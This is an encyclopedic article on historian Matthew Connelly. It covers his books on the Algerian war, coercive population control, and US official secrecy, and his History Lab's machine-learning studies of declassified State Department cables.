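# Matthew Connelly: historian of state secrecy and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

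## Training, early career and two international histories

Matthew Connelly (born 1967) is an American historian at Columbia University in New York. He works in international history, the study of relations between states and across borders, using the archives of several countries. He has written books on Algeria's war of independence, the twentieth-century campaign to slow population growth and, in *The Declassification Engine* (2023), American official secrecy. A classified record is a government document that only people with official clearance may lawfully see, and declassification is the review and public release of such records. Connelly founded History Lab, a Columbia project that applies data science to declassified documents, and is a former director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction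 or of an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

His faculty page, Columbia University's *Connelly, Matthew*, and the biography that CSER keeps of its former director supply most of the outline of his career:

- 1990: BA from Columbia, after a year reading history at Cambridge
- 1997: PhD from Yale, then a post at the University of Michigan
- By 2008: associate professor of history at Columbia, later full professor
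- 2009–2013: director of the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a research programme on nuclear war, pandemics and other planetary threats
- 2016–2023: co-director of Columbia's Institute for Social and Economic Research and Policy (ISERP)
- July 2023 – January 2025: director of CSER
- Since September 2024: Vice Dean for AI Initiatives in Columbia's Arts and Sciences

The last two posts overlapped by about four months. The vice deanship runs for three years, according to Columbia University's *Arts and Sciences Announces Two New Faculty Leadership Roles in AI* (2024).

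It is unclear whether Connelly's post at the London School of Economics was a visiting one. Columbia and CSER both list the school with Michigan as a place where he has been a professor, and list his visiting posts in Oslo, Sydney, Paris and Rio de Janeiro separately. An author biography, AbeBooks' *Matthew James Connelly*, lists the London post as a visiting one. The two university biographies share almost the same wording, so they count as one source, and neither dates the appointment.

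### *A Diplomatic Revolution* (2002)

Connelly's first book grew out of his Yale dissertation, "The Algerian War for Independence: An International History", which he wrote under Gaddis Smith, Paul Kennedy and William Quandt. He used the archives of several countries to write about the war of 1954–1962 as an international contest involving the superpowers, Egypt, Britain, Germany and China. This approach was new because people mostly remembered the war as a French national drama, with mutinies, settler revolts and Charles de Gaulle's eventual decision to "grant" independence.

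In French law, northern Algeria was part of France rather than a colony, and its *départements* fell under the North Atlantic Treaty. Nearly a million European settlers lived there among some 9 million Muslims, half of whom were usually out of work by 1954. The Front de Libération Nationale (FLN) led the revolt against French rule. According to the publisher's synopsis at Powell's, a bookseller, its leaders recognised that a purely military struggle was futile. They took their case abroad, to foreign capitals, the United Nations and the press.

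The book centres on why this worked. The historian Julia Clancy-Smith (2012), in *The End of Empire and the Transnational System*, sets out three paradoxes on which Connelly built it. First, French bargaining power shrank as French military force in Algeria grew. Second, France insisted that the revolt was an internal French affair, but its efforts to keep other countries out drew them further in. Third, on globalisation, Connelly argues that the war helped to form the system in which foreign opinion, international bodies and mass media could constrain even a great power, and in which people with few other weapons could use publicity. He also described two struggles for independence in the same war, Algeria's from France and France's from the United States.

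The autumn of 1960 shows the strategy at work. The FLN by then had a provisional government, with Belkacem Krim as foreign minister. *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001), Connelly's article on the same war, opens in October and November of that year, amid tension over Berlin, Laos, the Congo and the nuclear balance. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations session at which he famously pounded the table. He embraced Krim in front of the cameras, which amounted to de facto recognition of the provisional government. Meanwhile, its president, Ferhat Abbas, was courting the Chinese in Beijing.

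None of this made the FLN a Soviet client. Krim had written one of his first memoranda as foreign minister on "Our Foreign Policy and the Cold War", and he welcomed a deadline that gave the Americans and British two months to act if they wanted to keep Algeria from becoming a Cold War theatre. Even without holding any towns, the Algerians could use the superpowers' rivalry to press Washington, and through it Paris.

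*Taking Off the Cold War Lens*, Connelly's June 2000 article in the *American Historical Review*, challenged a consensus among diplomatic historians that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the Third World only as a front in the contest with Moscow. The historians he criticised included John Lewis Gaddis, whom he thanks for reading a draft. Connelly quoted Dulles worrying about a conflict with "the great mass of mankind which is non-white and non-European", whether or not the Soviets were involved. French officials explained Algerian unrest by demography. The Muslim population was growing twice as fast as the settler population, and its share of the city of Algiers rose from 26 to 46 per cent between 1926 and 1954. The French demographer Alfred Sauvy, who coined the term "Third World", drew a general law from the Algerian case that population growth drives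 political expansion.

So on Connelly's reading, later historians used the "Cold War lens" more than the policymakers did. The quotations show that Dulles and others had a second fear, but they are weaker evidence that this fear changed what the United States did. Connelly concedes that the policy of appeasing anti-Western feeling was consistent with Cold War concerns, though he denies that it depended on them entirely. When two motives could each explain the same policy, historians can rarely determine from memoranda alone which one was decisive.

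Specialists received the book well. A 2003 notice, *Matthew Connelly, A Diplomatic Revolution*, called its treatment of the diplomacy an "important and highly original contribution". Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East, later described it as the first major international history of the war and used it as the starting point for a review of newer books. Clancy-Smith places Connelly in a cohort that moved American diplomatic history away from relying on American sources, though she adds that he reflected that shift as well as helping to cause it.

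Her one quibble is with the title of the 2011 French edition, *L'arme secrète du FLN* ("The FLN's secret weapon"). She points out that the weapon Connelly describes was publicity, which can hardly have been secret. She blames the publisher and says she is not criticising the work itself. *L'arme secrète du FLN*, a review from the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer, the French academy for overseas studies, also criticises the title as needlessly catchy and even reductive. The subtitle, "how de Gaulle lost the Algerian war", does at least convey one of Connelly's more contentious points, that de Gaulle was less far-sighted about the end of empire than earlier historians had claimed.

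The book won five prizes. The American Historical Association awarded it the George Louis Beer Prize and the Paul Birdsall Prize. Lists of winners usually date the Beer Prize to 2002, while Clancy-Smith dates both prizes to 2003. The book also won the Stuart L. Bernath Book Prize from the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations in 2003, and the Akira Iriye International History Book Award and the Edgar S. Furniss Book Award in 2004. Connelly received a Guggenheim Fellowship the same year.

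### *Fatal Misconception* (2008)

Connelly came to his next subject, population control, through the French officials who counted Algerian births. *Fatal Misconception: The Struggle to Control World Population* is a history of policies to lower or steer birth rates across whole populations, as distinct from individuals' choice of birth control. He finished it as a fellow of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, in 2006–07, and *The Economist* and the *Financial Times* chose it as a book of the year.

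The movement was an odd alliance. Eugenicists wanted to breed "better" people and feared that the wrong ones were having the most children. Feminists such as Margaret Sanger, who coined the term "birth control", wanted women to govern their own bodies. Sanger was also sympathetic to eugenics, and in the 1930s the two camps came together under the slogan "family planning". Connelly remarks that the slogan left open who would do the planning. After 1945 a third group joined them, made up of people who feared that hungry populations would turn communist. Hugh Moore, who had made his fortune from Dixie Cups, said openly that he was not primarily interested in the humanitarian side of birth control.

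In *Reconceiving International History*, the historian Erez Manela (2009) most admires Connelly's reconstruction of the network that connected these people. In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd invited leading demographers and foundation officials to a private conference at Williamsburg, Virginia. The conference led to the Population Council, which paid to train demographers around the world. The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF) started in London the same year.

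Connelly explains how such an alliance arrived at coercion more through incentives than through villains. He gives a short version in "Controlling Passions", his essay in a *Wilson Quarterly* collection, Zachary, Miller and colleagues' *Saving the World* (2008). It begins with Stephen Enke, an economist at the Rand Corporation, who purported to prove that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device (IUD) would do 250 times as much for development as other kinds of aid. One of his studies reached President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 and helped persuade him to withhold food aid from India, which was under threat of famine. India was already committed to slowing population growth, and it then agreed to pay people who accepted either procedure.

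Congress then raised the family planning budget of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, to $50 million in 1969, a twentyfold increase in three years. The agency's head complained that he could not possibly spend it, and two years later Congress doubled it. Officials under pressure to spend the money needed results they could count, so programmes set numerical targets. By 1977 seven countries, including India, Egypt and South Korea, were paying staff by the number of IUDs they inserted. The need for countable results favoured IUDs and sterilisation over the pill, because administrators could not know whether a woman took the pills they gave her.

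The quality of care suffered. In a 1971 government study in the Indian state of Maharashtra, almost 58 per cent of women reported pain after IUD insertion and 43 per cent reported severe and excessive bleeding. Peace Corps volunteers in Bihar saw workers wipe the inserter on their saris between patients. When the volunteers told Ford Foundation consultants, they were told to concentrate on the targets. USAID also bought up a defective IUD, the Dalkon Shield, at a discount for export. American patients sued its maker, and nearly half a million women in 42 developing countries had received one before the 1975 recall.

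When targets still went unmet, foreign consultants advised governments to pay patients up to a month's wages for a sterilisation. Officials in Kerala ran a camp that carried out some 60,000 operations in one month of 1971. The number of operations rose and fell with the size of the payment and jumped when famine threatened, which makes it hard to believe that people were choosing freely. The payments also drew the wrong patients. One study found that almost half the men who had vasectomies in Uttar Pradesh were over fifty, and that their ages had been falsified.

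#### India, 1975–77

The worst case came under the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended the constitution and jailed more than 100,000 opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no formal office, took charge of population control. In passages of the book reproduced by the economics website Econlib (2008), Connelly writes that families refusing sterilisation might lose land allotments, irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences, medical care, pay rises and promotions. Policemen and train conductors had quotas to fill. In several towns the police and army fired on crowds to keep the sterilisation camps open.

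In one year, the government recorded 6.2 million vasectomies and about 2.05 million tubectomies (the female operation), more than three times the previous year's total. Its target had been 4.3 million. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, 1.7 million sterilisations took place in September 1976 alone, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. Official statistics recorded 1,774 deaths from botched operations, or about one in every 4,650 operations, but nobody counted the people whom officials took to the camps by force.

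Foreign donors knew much of this. A Swedish official acknowledged that the stories of young, unmarried men dragged to the operating table were "true in far too many cases". Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, flew to Delhi to offer support, and the Bank, Sweden and the IPPF decided to increase their funding.

In 1977 Gandhi called an election and lost. In the states with the largest increases in sterilisation, her Congress Party lost 141 of 142 seats, in areas where it had carried 80 per cent at the previous election. Connelly takes this as the verdict of people the planners had never consulted. The figure is striking, but it cannot isolate the effect of sterilisation, since the same voters had also lived through slum clearances, mass arrests and a censored press. A finer comparison may be possible, since Singh and Vincent (2026) report in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence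 of Violence* that the degree of coercion varied substantially between districts. They use that variation to look for long-run effects on violence.

Connelly calls the international movement's work a kind of imperialism, which he defines as the pursuit of unaccountable power. Manela finds the definition too broad to be useful, and adds that wanting such power is different from having it. After independence, Indian, Pakistani or Indonesian officials made the final decisions, and the book notes their enthusiasm but seldom explores it. India included family planning in its first development plan in 1952, when the international network was only just forming. In 1971 the IPPF reported that India was "going wild" with its sterilisation camps and advised an end to support. China's one-child policy, the largest and most coercive programme of all, began with few foreign connections. The most serious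 objection to the book as history seems to be that Connelly's framing tends to put the donors in the lead. Their conduct in 1976 is damning, but it makes them accomplices to a national government.

### Did the programmes work?

Women worldwide were having half as many children in 2008 as fifty years earlier. Connelly argues that family planning programmes explain at most about a quarter of that decline. He points to Brazil, Algeria and Turkey, where birth rates dropped dramatically despite minimal family planning efforts. He argues that it mattered more whether women wanted smaller families, which depended above all on whether girls went to school.

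If fertility halved, a quarter of the fall would equal one in eight of the births expected at the old rate, a very large number across the developing world. But a quarter is the upper bound for all programmes together, including voluntary ones, so it does not measure what coercion alone achieved.

In a review of *Fatal Misconception* for *Canadian Studies in Population*, the demographer Kevin McQuillan (2010) was unconvinced by Connelly's handling of the evidence. He found little demographic information in the book and thought Connelly too quick to dismiss fertility surveys from poor countries. He wrote that Connelly seemed unaware of research showing a latent demand for birth control even in nineteenth-century Europe. Such demand bears directly on the fertility claim because, if many couples already want fewer children than they have, supplying contraceptives can lower births without any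 change in schooling or income. McQuillan also thought that those who raised the alarm could claim, with some justification, to have helped lower birth rates, and that Connelly judged them with hindsight. Through the 1950s and 1960s, each new population projection had soon proved too low. McQuillan still urged all demographers to read the book.

Economists had by then lost interest in the question for their own reasons. In *Swimming?*, presented at a session on the book at the Population Association of America in April 2008, the economist Lant Pritchett (2008) observed that economic growth rates rise and fall within countries too sharply for slow-moving demography to explain. That supports Connelly's view that population was never the main cause of poverty. But Pritchett thought Connelly's account of the politics underplayed the rise of sexual freedom as a value in its own right. In his view,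 this did as much as feminism to defeat Catholic opposition to contraception.

### The argument over the book's effect

Many readers in the family planning field accepted the history but wished Connelly had not written about it. Nicholas Kristof, reviewing the book in the *New York Times* in March 2008, thought it fair to describe the forced sterilisations and the injuries from IUDs. But he wrote that the movement had since corrected itself and now saved women's lives in poor countries, and that those women would suffer again if its past discredited its present work.

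Helen Epstein heard a blunter version of this criticism while preparing her review for The New York Review of Books that August. Friends in the field were angry with Connelly for handing "fuel to the furnace" of the Christian right. She partly agreed with them, writing that most programmes were not coercive and that Connelly dwelt too much on those that were and too little on what contraception had done for women. But she answered that the programmes themselves had supplied the fuel and the historians had only reported it. She puts the payments for sterilisation in India at nearly three times an average annual wage, whereas Connelly put them at a month's wages in his essay.

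Mahmood Mamdani, a professor of government at Columbia, endorsed the book without reservation. He wrote that it showed that the difference between population control and birth control is the difference between coercion and choice. Mamdani had ties to Connelly and his work. They taught at the same university, and Connelly's essay draws on Mamdani's fieldwork in the Punjab, where parents grumbled that aid workers offered them no health care other than birth control.

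Connelly answered the fear of political damage by arguing that family planning had been resting on the wrong argument. He told the magazine *Salon* in September 2008 that its advocates should base their case for both contraception and safe, legal abortion on reproductive rights. He had made this argument at more length that April in a debate with Robert Engelman of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group. The Wilson Center's *More or Less?* (2008) summarises the debate. Connelly warned that people in poor countries would go on suspecting a hidden agenda as long as family planning organisations avoided their own history. Engelman agreed that individuals must make their own decisions about childbearing, but unlike Connelly he thought population numbers mattered. He believed that slower population growth also eases conflict and environmental damage, and he saw no harm in governments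 paying for reproductive choice partly for that reason.

The rights argument did not win over religious conservatives, despite the fears of Kristof's side. *The Population Bomb*, a review in First Things, a journal of religion and public life, objected that Connelly condemned the Catholic Church's encouragement of large families along with state-enforced limits on births, as if both were population control. He does treat them alike, which is consistent with his view that planning other people's families is wrong, whether the aim is more births or fewer.

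According to CSER, Connelly has testified before Congress on population policy and has consulted for the Gates Foundation and for the World Bank, whose conduct in India he had sharply criticised.

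## History Lab: data science applied to declassified records

After *Fatal Misconception*, Connelly planned a book on how well the Pentagon had forecast Soviet military behaviour. He gave up in spring 2009 because the archives held a fair amount on the forecasting programme's beginnings in the 1960s but very little from later decades. *The Ghost Files* (Craig, 2013), a profile in Columbia's alumni magazine, traces History Lab to that failure. Connelly thought that if the government would not release the missing records on time, data mining might at least show what kinds of records were missing.

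In the autumn of 2012 Connelly obtained the raw text of the State Department's first electronic files and called David Madigan, a Columbia statistician who had written algorithms to predict the side effects of medicines. Several computer scientists joined them, and they named the project the Declassification Engine. Poynter, a journalism institute, dates the start to September 2012, but Connelly told Glasberg (2023), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, that work began in 2013. A review of *The Declassification Engine* in a library journal dates History Lab to 2014. The dates probably differ because the project began informally and took its present name once it had a large grant.

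Reviewers had withheld the text of about 250,000 cables in the files and released only metadata, such as the date, subject and sender. The team counted the words in this metadata and found "boulder" in thousands of records. It referred to Operation Boulder, a programme under President Nixon that scrutinised visa applicants with Arab-sounding names. Reviewers had often released files on it until April 2002, when they almost stopped. The Bush administration may have wanted to avoid comparisons with its own no-fly list, but Connelly said the pattern was "not a smoking gun". Officials had told reviewers to be more cautious in general after the attacks of September 2001, which could also explain the drop.

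### Money and documents

The first award, $150,000, came from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which Columbia and Stanford run jointly. A much larger grant from the MacArthur Foundation then allowed Connelly to create History Lab. Price (2018), in *Columbia University Libraries*, reported that Arcadia, a charitable fund, gave $407,000 to build up the database with the university's libraries. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also supported the lab, as did the National Endowment for the Humanities by January 2023. Later that year the NSF awarded another grant for research on the malicious use of large language models.

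It is unclear whether the lab lost any funding in the federal grant cancellations of 2025. WBHM's *Cultural groups across U.S. told that federal humanities grants are terminated* reported that the NEH was cancelling millions of dollars in grants it had already awarded from fiscal years 2021 to 2025. In a September 2025 press release, History Lab (2025) still listed the NEH and the NSF among the bodies that had supported it, and mentioned no cancellation.

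The lab calls its database the Freedom of Information Archive. History Lab puts it at nearly 5 million documents and more than 18 million pages, and the press release rounds this up to "over 5 million". The collections include:

- State Department cables from 1973 to 1979
- the CIA's CREST collection of declassified files, 1941–2005
- the president's daily intelligence briefings, 1946–1977
- *Foreign Relations of the United States* (FRUS), the State Department's official documentary history, in more than 450 volumes
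- records from the Pentagon and NATO

The lab describes this as the largest database of its kind in the world. WNYC Studios cited government figures of about 1.4 billion pages declassified since 1980, so the database's 18 million pages would be little more than 1 per cent of that.

### Teaching a program to recognise a secret

Cables, the secure telegrams that passed between Washington and its embassies, suit this research because each is labelled with its date, sender, recipient, secrecy marking and subject codes, called TAGS, such as SHUM for human rights. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), Connelly and three co-authors tested whether a program could predict the secrecy marking from the rest of the cable.

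The researchers collected released cables from the 1970s and dropped those with missing text or labels, which left 981,083. Officials had marked 62,312 of them Secret, 270,477 Confidential, 280,251 Limited Official Use and 368,043 Unclassified. The collection has no Top Secret cables.

The team then turned the text into features, the numbers that a learning algorithm works on. They used a "bag of words", which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. For the message text, they counted the 15,000 most common words. They made similar counts for the subject line, keywords, TAGS, responsible office, and sender and recipient. They used only information available before a cable went out, because a program meant to advise the drafter would have access to nothing else.

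They then trained the classifier, giving it cables together with their markings so that it could fit weights to the features that went with secrecy. After trying twelve algorithms, they combined the best seven in a weighted vote. To test the result they divided the cables into three parts and had the program predict markings for cables it had not seen in training. They ran the test with four definitions of a secret:

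| What the program had to separate | Share of secrets caught (recall) | Share of flagged cables that were secrets (precision) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified from all three higher markings | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Unclassified and Limited Official Use from Confidential and Secret | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| Secret from everything else | 62% | 80% | 97% |
| Unclassified from Confidential and Secret, leaving out Limited Official Use | 92% | 93% | 93% |

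The paper's main result, that the program identified 90 per cent of classified cables with under 11 per cent false positives, comes from the top row. The 11 per cent is the share of flagged cables that were actually unclassified. The false positive rate is more usually defined as the share of all unclassified cables that were wrongly flagged, which was about 19 per cent. The 97 per cent accuracy for Secret cables can also mislead, because so few cables were Secret that a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93.6 per cent.

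Still, official secrecy in the 1970s clearly followed patterns. Almost 93 per cent of cables to the State Department from the arms control talks with Moscow were classified Secret, compared with 5 of the 4,213 cables with the keyword "meats". About 15 per cent of cables on Middle Eastern countries were Secret, compared with about 2 per cent of those on Latin America. The overall level of secrecy hardly changed when Henry Kissinger left as secretary of state and Jimmy Carter, who had promised an open foreign policy, became president.

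The program's apparent mistakes were often cables that officials had misclassified. It did not flag one Secret cable that reported a hotel booking in Egypt for two visitors, although such a trip might have been sensitive, according to the paper. It did flag an Unclassified cable that relayed a confidential informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. In Fresh Air's *Is The U.S. Gov't Designating Too Many Documents As 'Classified'?* (2023), Connelly described a blind test in which colleagues who had held security clearances judged such cables. He said they agreed with the algorithm more often than with the original officials, but he gave no figures.

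Souza and colleagues also found that the electronic system had lost the text of 22 per cent of Secret cables, against 6.5 per cent of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. Most of the gaps date from 1975–76, and they ended when Kissinger left office. One missing cable, from December 1975, records the meeting in Jakarta at which he and President Ford accepted Indonesia's plan to take East Timor. A paper copy survived. The National Archives blames data migration for some of the losses but says that some telegrams were deleted intentionally. The researchers acknowledge that the data cannot establish a motive.

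### How many secrets would get out?

Suppose that an archive had used the Secret-only classifier to decide which of these cables to release without human review. The program caught 62 per cent of the 62,312 Secret cables, so it missed 38 per cent:

62,312 × 0.38 ≈ 23,700

About 23,700 Secret cables would have gone out by mistake, roughly one in every 40 released. But reviewers would have had to read only the 48,000 or so cables that the program flagged, 5 per cent of the total. The archive could lower the threshold for flagging, which would catch more secrets but send reviewers more harmless cables. Even if the program caught 99 per cent of Secret cables, an illustrative figure, it would miss 623.

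The test counted a cable as secret if an official had once marked it so. Every cable in the test was already public, and some should never have been marked secret. Human reviewers also let dangerous documents through. In *From the Page* (2023), the published preface to *The Declassification Engine*, Connelly mentions sniper manuals and recipes for high explosives on the open shelves of the National Archives. Nobody has measured how often officials disagree about the same document. Souza and colleagues asked for double-blind tests of this, because the machine's error rate can't be compared with a human one until someone measures it.

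### Finding events in the traffic

A historian searching an archive usually has to know what to look for. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (2017), Gao, Goetz and colleagues, including Connelly, tried to find important events without specifying them in advance. They used only the dates and TAGS of about 1.9 million communications from 1973 to 1977, not the text. The paper later appeared in the *Annals of Applied Statistics*.

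For each tag, the team calculated its share of each day's traffic. They then fitted a line made of flat steps to these daily shares, with a penalty for every extra step so that the line would ignore random wobbles. A stretch where the line stays above the tag's normal level is a "burst". Its strength is

S = Σ [log L(p̂ₜ) − log L(p₀)]

summed over the days of the burst. Here p̂ₜ is the fitted share on day t, p₀ is the baseline (one standard deviation above the tag's average share), and L is the likelihood of that day's count under each. A burst therefore ranks high if it is tall, long or both.

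The two strongest bursts were not historical events. The strongest, for visas, seems to reflect archivists' decision to stop keeping visa records. The second came from a transport tag that diplomats overused until 1974 and then largely dropped. The next ten were much better and included Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel, the Yom Kippur War and the Cyprus crisis, all of which appear in the four reference works the team consulted. Further down the ranking, the method found a little-studied 1975 United Nations debate on the command of foreign forces in South Korea. Historians would want discoveries like this, but the team did not systematically check hundreds of bursts or count the known events that the method missed.

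Statisticians later improved on this kind of work. *Spatiotemporal Clustering with Neyman-Scott Processes via Connections to Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2022) applied a model of senders, recipients and timing to 34,732 cables from the summer of 1976. The model separated the American Bicentennial from Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe, both on 4 July. A simpler model with one cluster per week had merged the two events.

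### Do people know when they are living through history?

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything that had happened so far could not judge an event's significance, because that depends on what happens next. Connelly and colleagues tested this idea in "Predicting History" (Risi, Sharma et al., 2019), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the State Department's historians had chosen 1,723 of them, or 0.09 per cent, for FRUS, and the team treated selection as a measure of historical significance.

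Two historians weighted 22 items of metadata to estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time. These items included urgency, secrecy and the "Cherokee" label, which marked cables for the attention of the president or secretary of state. The team also built a machine-learning model to stand in for Danto's chronicler, using the full metadata and the topics in the text. They trained it on cables up to 1978 and tested it on about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which 168 later appeared in FRUS.

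The importance score picked out 770 cables, of which 17 were in FRUS. The model picked 200, of which 27 were. It missed 141 others in FRUS, including a brief administrative cable about the State Department's policy against hiring gay people, which later historians saw as part of the history of gay rights. Connelly told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present".

The result supports Danto, with some reservations. A success rate of 27 in 200 is poor, but it is about 260 times better than picking cables at random. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as its correct picks, and FRUS editors lacked the time to read every cable and the space to print every good one. The importance score is also a reconstruction by modern historians, since nobody asked the diplomats what they thought. Risi and colleagues suggested using the model as an "artificial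 archivist". If they tuned it to miss fewer cables, it might find more than 80 per cent of those in FRUS, but historians would have more false alarms to discard.

### What language models have changed

None of these programs could read a cable as a person would. A bag-of-words model, for example, cannot distinguish "Egypt warned Israel" from "Israel warned Egypt". Current language models can, and they can also sort documents by following written instructions, without a million labelled examples. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to find and score diplomatic events between pairs of countries from 1960 to 2024. This method is far more flexible than counting tags, but its coverage can be thin. The model recorded six events between the United States and Russia in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Web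 search also relies on public sources, which leave out much of what governments do. Gao and colleagues used secret cables because of this problem.

In September 2025, History Lab opened a conversational search of its archive. The software converts documents and questions into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It retrieves the documents closest to the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. About 300 people tried it in a six-month pilot. The lab published usage figures and the source code, but its announcement included no measure of how often the answers were right.

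In 2016, Souza and colleagues identified a limit that better models do not remove. If officials marked similar cables differently, no program can predict the markings perfectly.

### The mosaic effect

Documents that are harmless on their own may reveal a secret when someone puts them together. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor, gave Craig a hypothetical case in which one document mentions a café, another a waiter, others a street and a city, and another an unnamed CIA informant. A computer that compares them might produce a short list of possible informants. Government lawyers have used this "mosaic" argument in court to withhold documents that look harmless. Pozen finds the argument plausible but thinks judges accept it too readily.

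In the spring of 2013 Connelly told journalists that software might one day guess the words that censors had blacked out in documents. Wired, the New Yorker and the Columbia Journalism Review were among those that covered the project, called the Declassification Engine. According to Craig, their reporters asked whether a computer's guess could count as a leak, and whether it would matter if the guess was right.

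A foundation considering a grant hired former government lawyers, at about $1,000 an hour, to examine the question. By Connelly's account, they warned that he might be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, the main American law against disclosing defence secrets, and that the foundation's staff might be accused of aiding him. Columbia's lawyer replied that prosecutors would have to prove possession of actual classified information, and the team had only declassified documents. Connelly added that guessing redacted words was beyond the project's scope and that the team would show anything risky to responsible people before publishing it.

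The lawyers had some reason to worry about redactions. The Brown Institute funded the project in 2013–14, and its project description, *The Declassification Engine*, lists predicting redacted text among the things the team would examine. Craig reports that the researchers held off on this while they considered the law and ethics, and set up a steering committee to advise them. Connelly said they might exclude names if they went ahead.

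The foundation approved the money but then demanded permanent nondisclosure agreements from everyone on the team, including student volunteers. Connelly thought nobody would join on those terms. MacArthur funded the project anyway.

The legal answer seems strong, but it does not settle whether combining public documents is safe. Pozen feared that officials would respond by withholding whole documents instead of releasing them with redactions. Robert Jervis, a Columbia political scientist who chaired the CIA's historical review panel, said some reviewers might work even more slowly. He also said the agency kept CREST off the internet, on terminals at the National Archives in Maryland, partly to prevent data mining. Anyone can now search CREST and other collections through History Lab's language model.

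## The Declassification Engine and its case against official secrecy

*The Declassification Engine: What History Reveals About America's Top Secrets* (2023) takes its title from the project that alarmed the foundation's lawyers, but most of the book is history. Connelly argues that the US government was unusually open until the Second World War, when it built a secrecy system that it never dismantled. Officials have used that system to protect the country and to hide incompetence, crimes and military insubordination, and it now holds more secrets than anyone can review or guard.

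He calls this system the "dark state" and distinguishes it from the "deep state" of conspiracy theories, in which officials act behind the president's back. In a winter 2022–23 interview with Columbia Magazine, *What Declassified Government Documents Reveal About America’s Dark Secrets*, he said that the secrecy extends to presidents, who set the rules and enjoy the power.

### An open republic and its end

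Connelly describes the early republic as radically transparent. He told Tumin (2023), in *Why Government Secrets Keep Bursting into the Open*, that it had a tiny military establishment and no apparatus for foreign intelligence or domestic surveillance. During the Civil War, other governments kept their diplomacy in code, but Abraham Lincoln's administration published its dispatches because he thought more people would support the Union if they knew why it was fighting. The government created intelligence agencies and secrecy rules during wars and dismantled them when each war ended, but it kept them after 1945.

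Terence Check, a lawyer at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief in a personal capacity, wondered whether Connelly had cherry-picked the evidence for this early openness. The book addresses some of the counter-evidence. Its notes cite the *Federalist Papers* on the need for "secrecy and despatch", and President Polk's defence of secrecy while the country seized land from Native Americans and Mexicans. Connelly also told Tumin that enslaved people lived under surveillance. His claim is more convincing as one about the early republic's lack of permanent institutions than as one about its leaders' candour.

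Presidents since then have regularly promised to reverse the trend. Connelly reviews their broken promises in *Why Do Documents Marked Secret Keep Showing Up in Strange Places?*, a 2023 article for the *New York Times*. Eisenhower reduced the number of agencies that could create secrets and abolished the catch-all marking "restricted". His Defense Department found that this made little difference to overclassification, the marking of information as secret when its release would do no real harm. Carter, Clinton and Obama have the best reputations as reformers, but the number of new secrets created each year grew greatly under all three.

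### Pearl Harbor

Connelly calls the Japanese attack of December 1941 the dark state's "original secret". He argues that Roosevelt and his closest advisers had known for weeks that Japan would attack somewhere, and that they had provoked it. Roosevelt wanted to enter the war, but large majorities of Americans opposed doing so. Connelly rejects the theory that Roosevelt knew the target, because Roosevelt needed only an attack, not a massacre of 2,400 Americans.

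The historian Charles Beard made a version of the provocation argument in 1948, and Marc Trachtenberg, on whom Connelly relies heavily, revived it in 2006. Part of the evidence is that Washington cut off Japan's oil and responded to Japanese attempts at a settlement with very stiff terms. In 1943 Roosevelt told Stalin he doubted he could have sent American forces to Europe without the Japanese attack. That remark shows that the attack solved a political problem for him, but not that he sought it. According to the book's notes, the heads of the army and navy urged him in November 1941 to avoid war and gain time.

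Connelly's claim about the warnings is better supported. American codebreakers were reading Japanese messages, and he says the military held intelligence that would have alerted the commanders in Hawaii, but incompetence and overzealous protection of the codebreaking secret kept it from them. With it, they could probably have prevented the attack or at least prepared for it.

He draws lessons from this that apply well beyond 1941. Secrecy can endanger the people it is supposed to protect, because commanders can't use intelligence they never see. Catastrophic attacks "almost never come out of nowhere", he writes, so when a government claims it was surprised, historians should look for warnings that it mishandled. He also applies this to the attacks of September 2001. He also argues that a president who controls what the public knows can take the country to war on false pretences.

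In *Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification?*, a critical review for The Bulwark, Schoenfeld (2023) accepts that secrecy slowed the warnings but says that lax secrecy did harm too. In the 1920s and 1930s the codebreaker Herbert Yardley revealed that the United States could read Japanese codes. Japan tightened them, and American codebreakers fell behind. According to Schoenfeld, Connelly never discusses this. The omission matters because the episode shows that the codebreaking secret was worth keeping from Japan. But it does not justify the secrecy that slowed warnings to the commanders in Hawaii, who were on the same side as the codebreakers.

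### "Need to know" and the bomb

Officials can place a programme in a "compartment", so that even people with the right security clearance need specific permission to see it, which they get only if they need the information for their work. The aim is to limit how much any one spy or leaker can reveal. But compartments can also keep analysts from learning that related documents exist, and so from asking for them.

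General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, decided that everything to do with the bomb had to be top secret, with little distinction between weapon designs and trivia. Connelly sees this as the start of a "hyperinflation" of secrecy that made every secret harder to protect. Soviet spies got into the project anyway, while the American public knew nothing about it.

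Schoenfeld asks how it could have been otherwise in a race with Nazi Germany, and he takes the spying as a sign that the project was, if anything, not secretive enough. Connelly answers in the book that the secrecy was "never just about winning World War II" and also served to keep the United States ahead of every potential rival and to keep Congress out. The spying is consistent with both views, since one would expect it whether Groves spread his guards too thinly or had too few.

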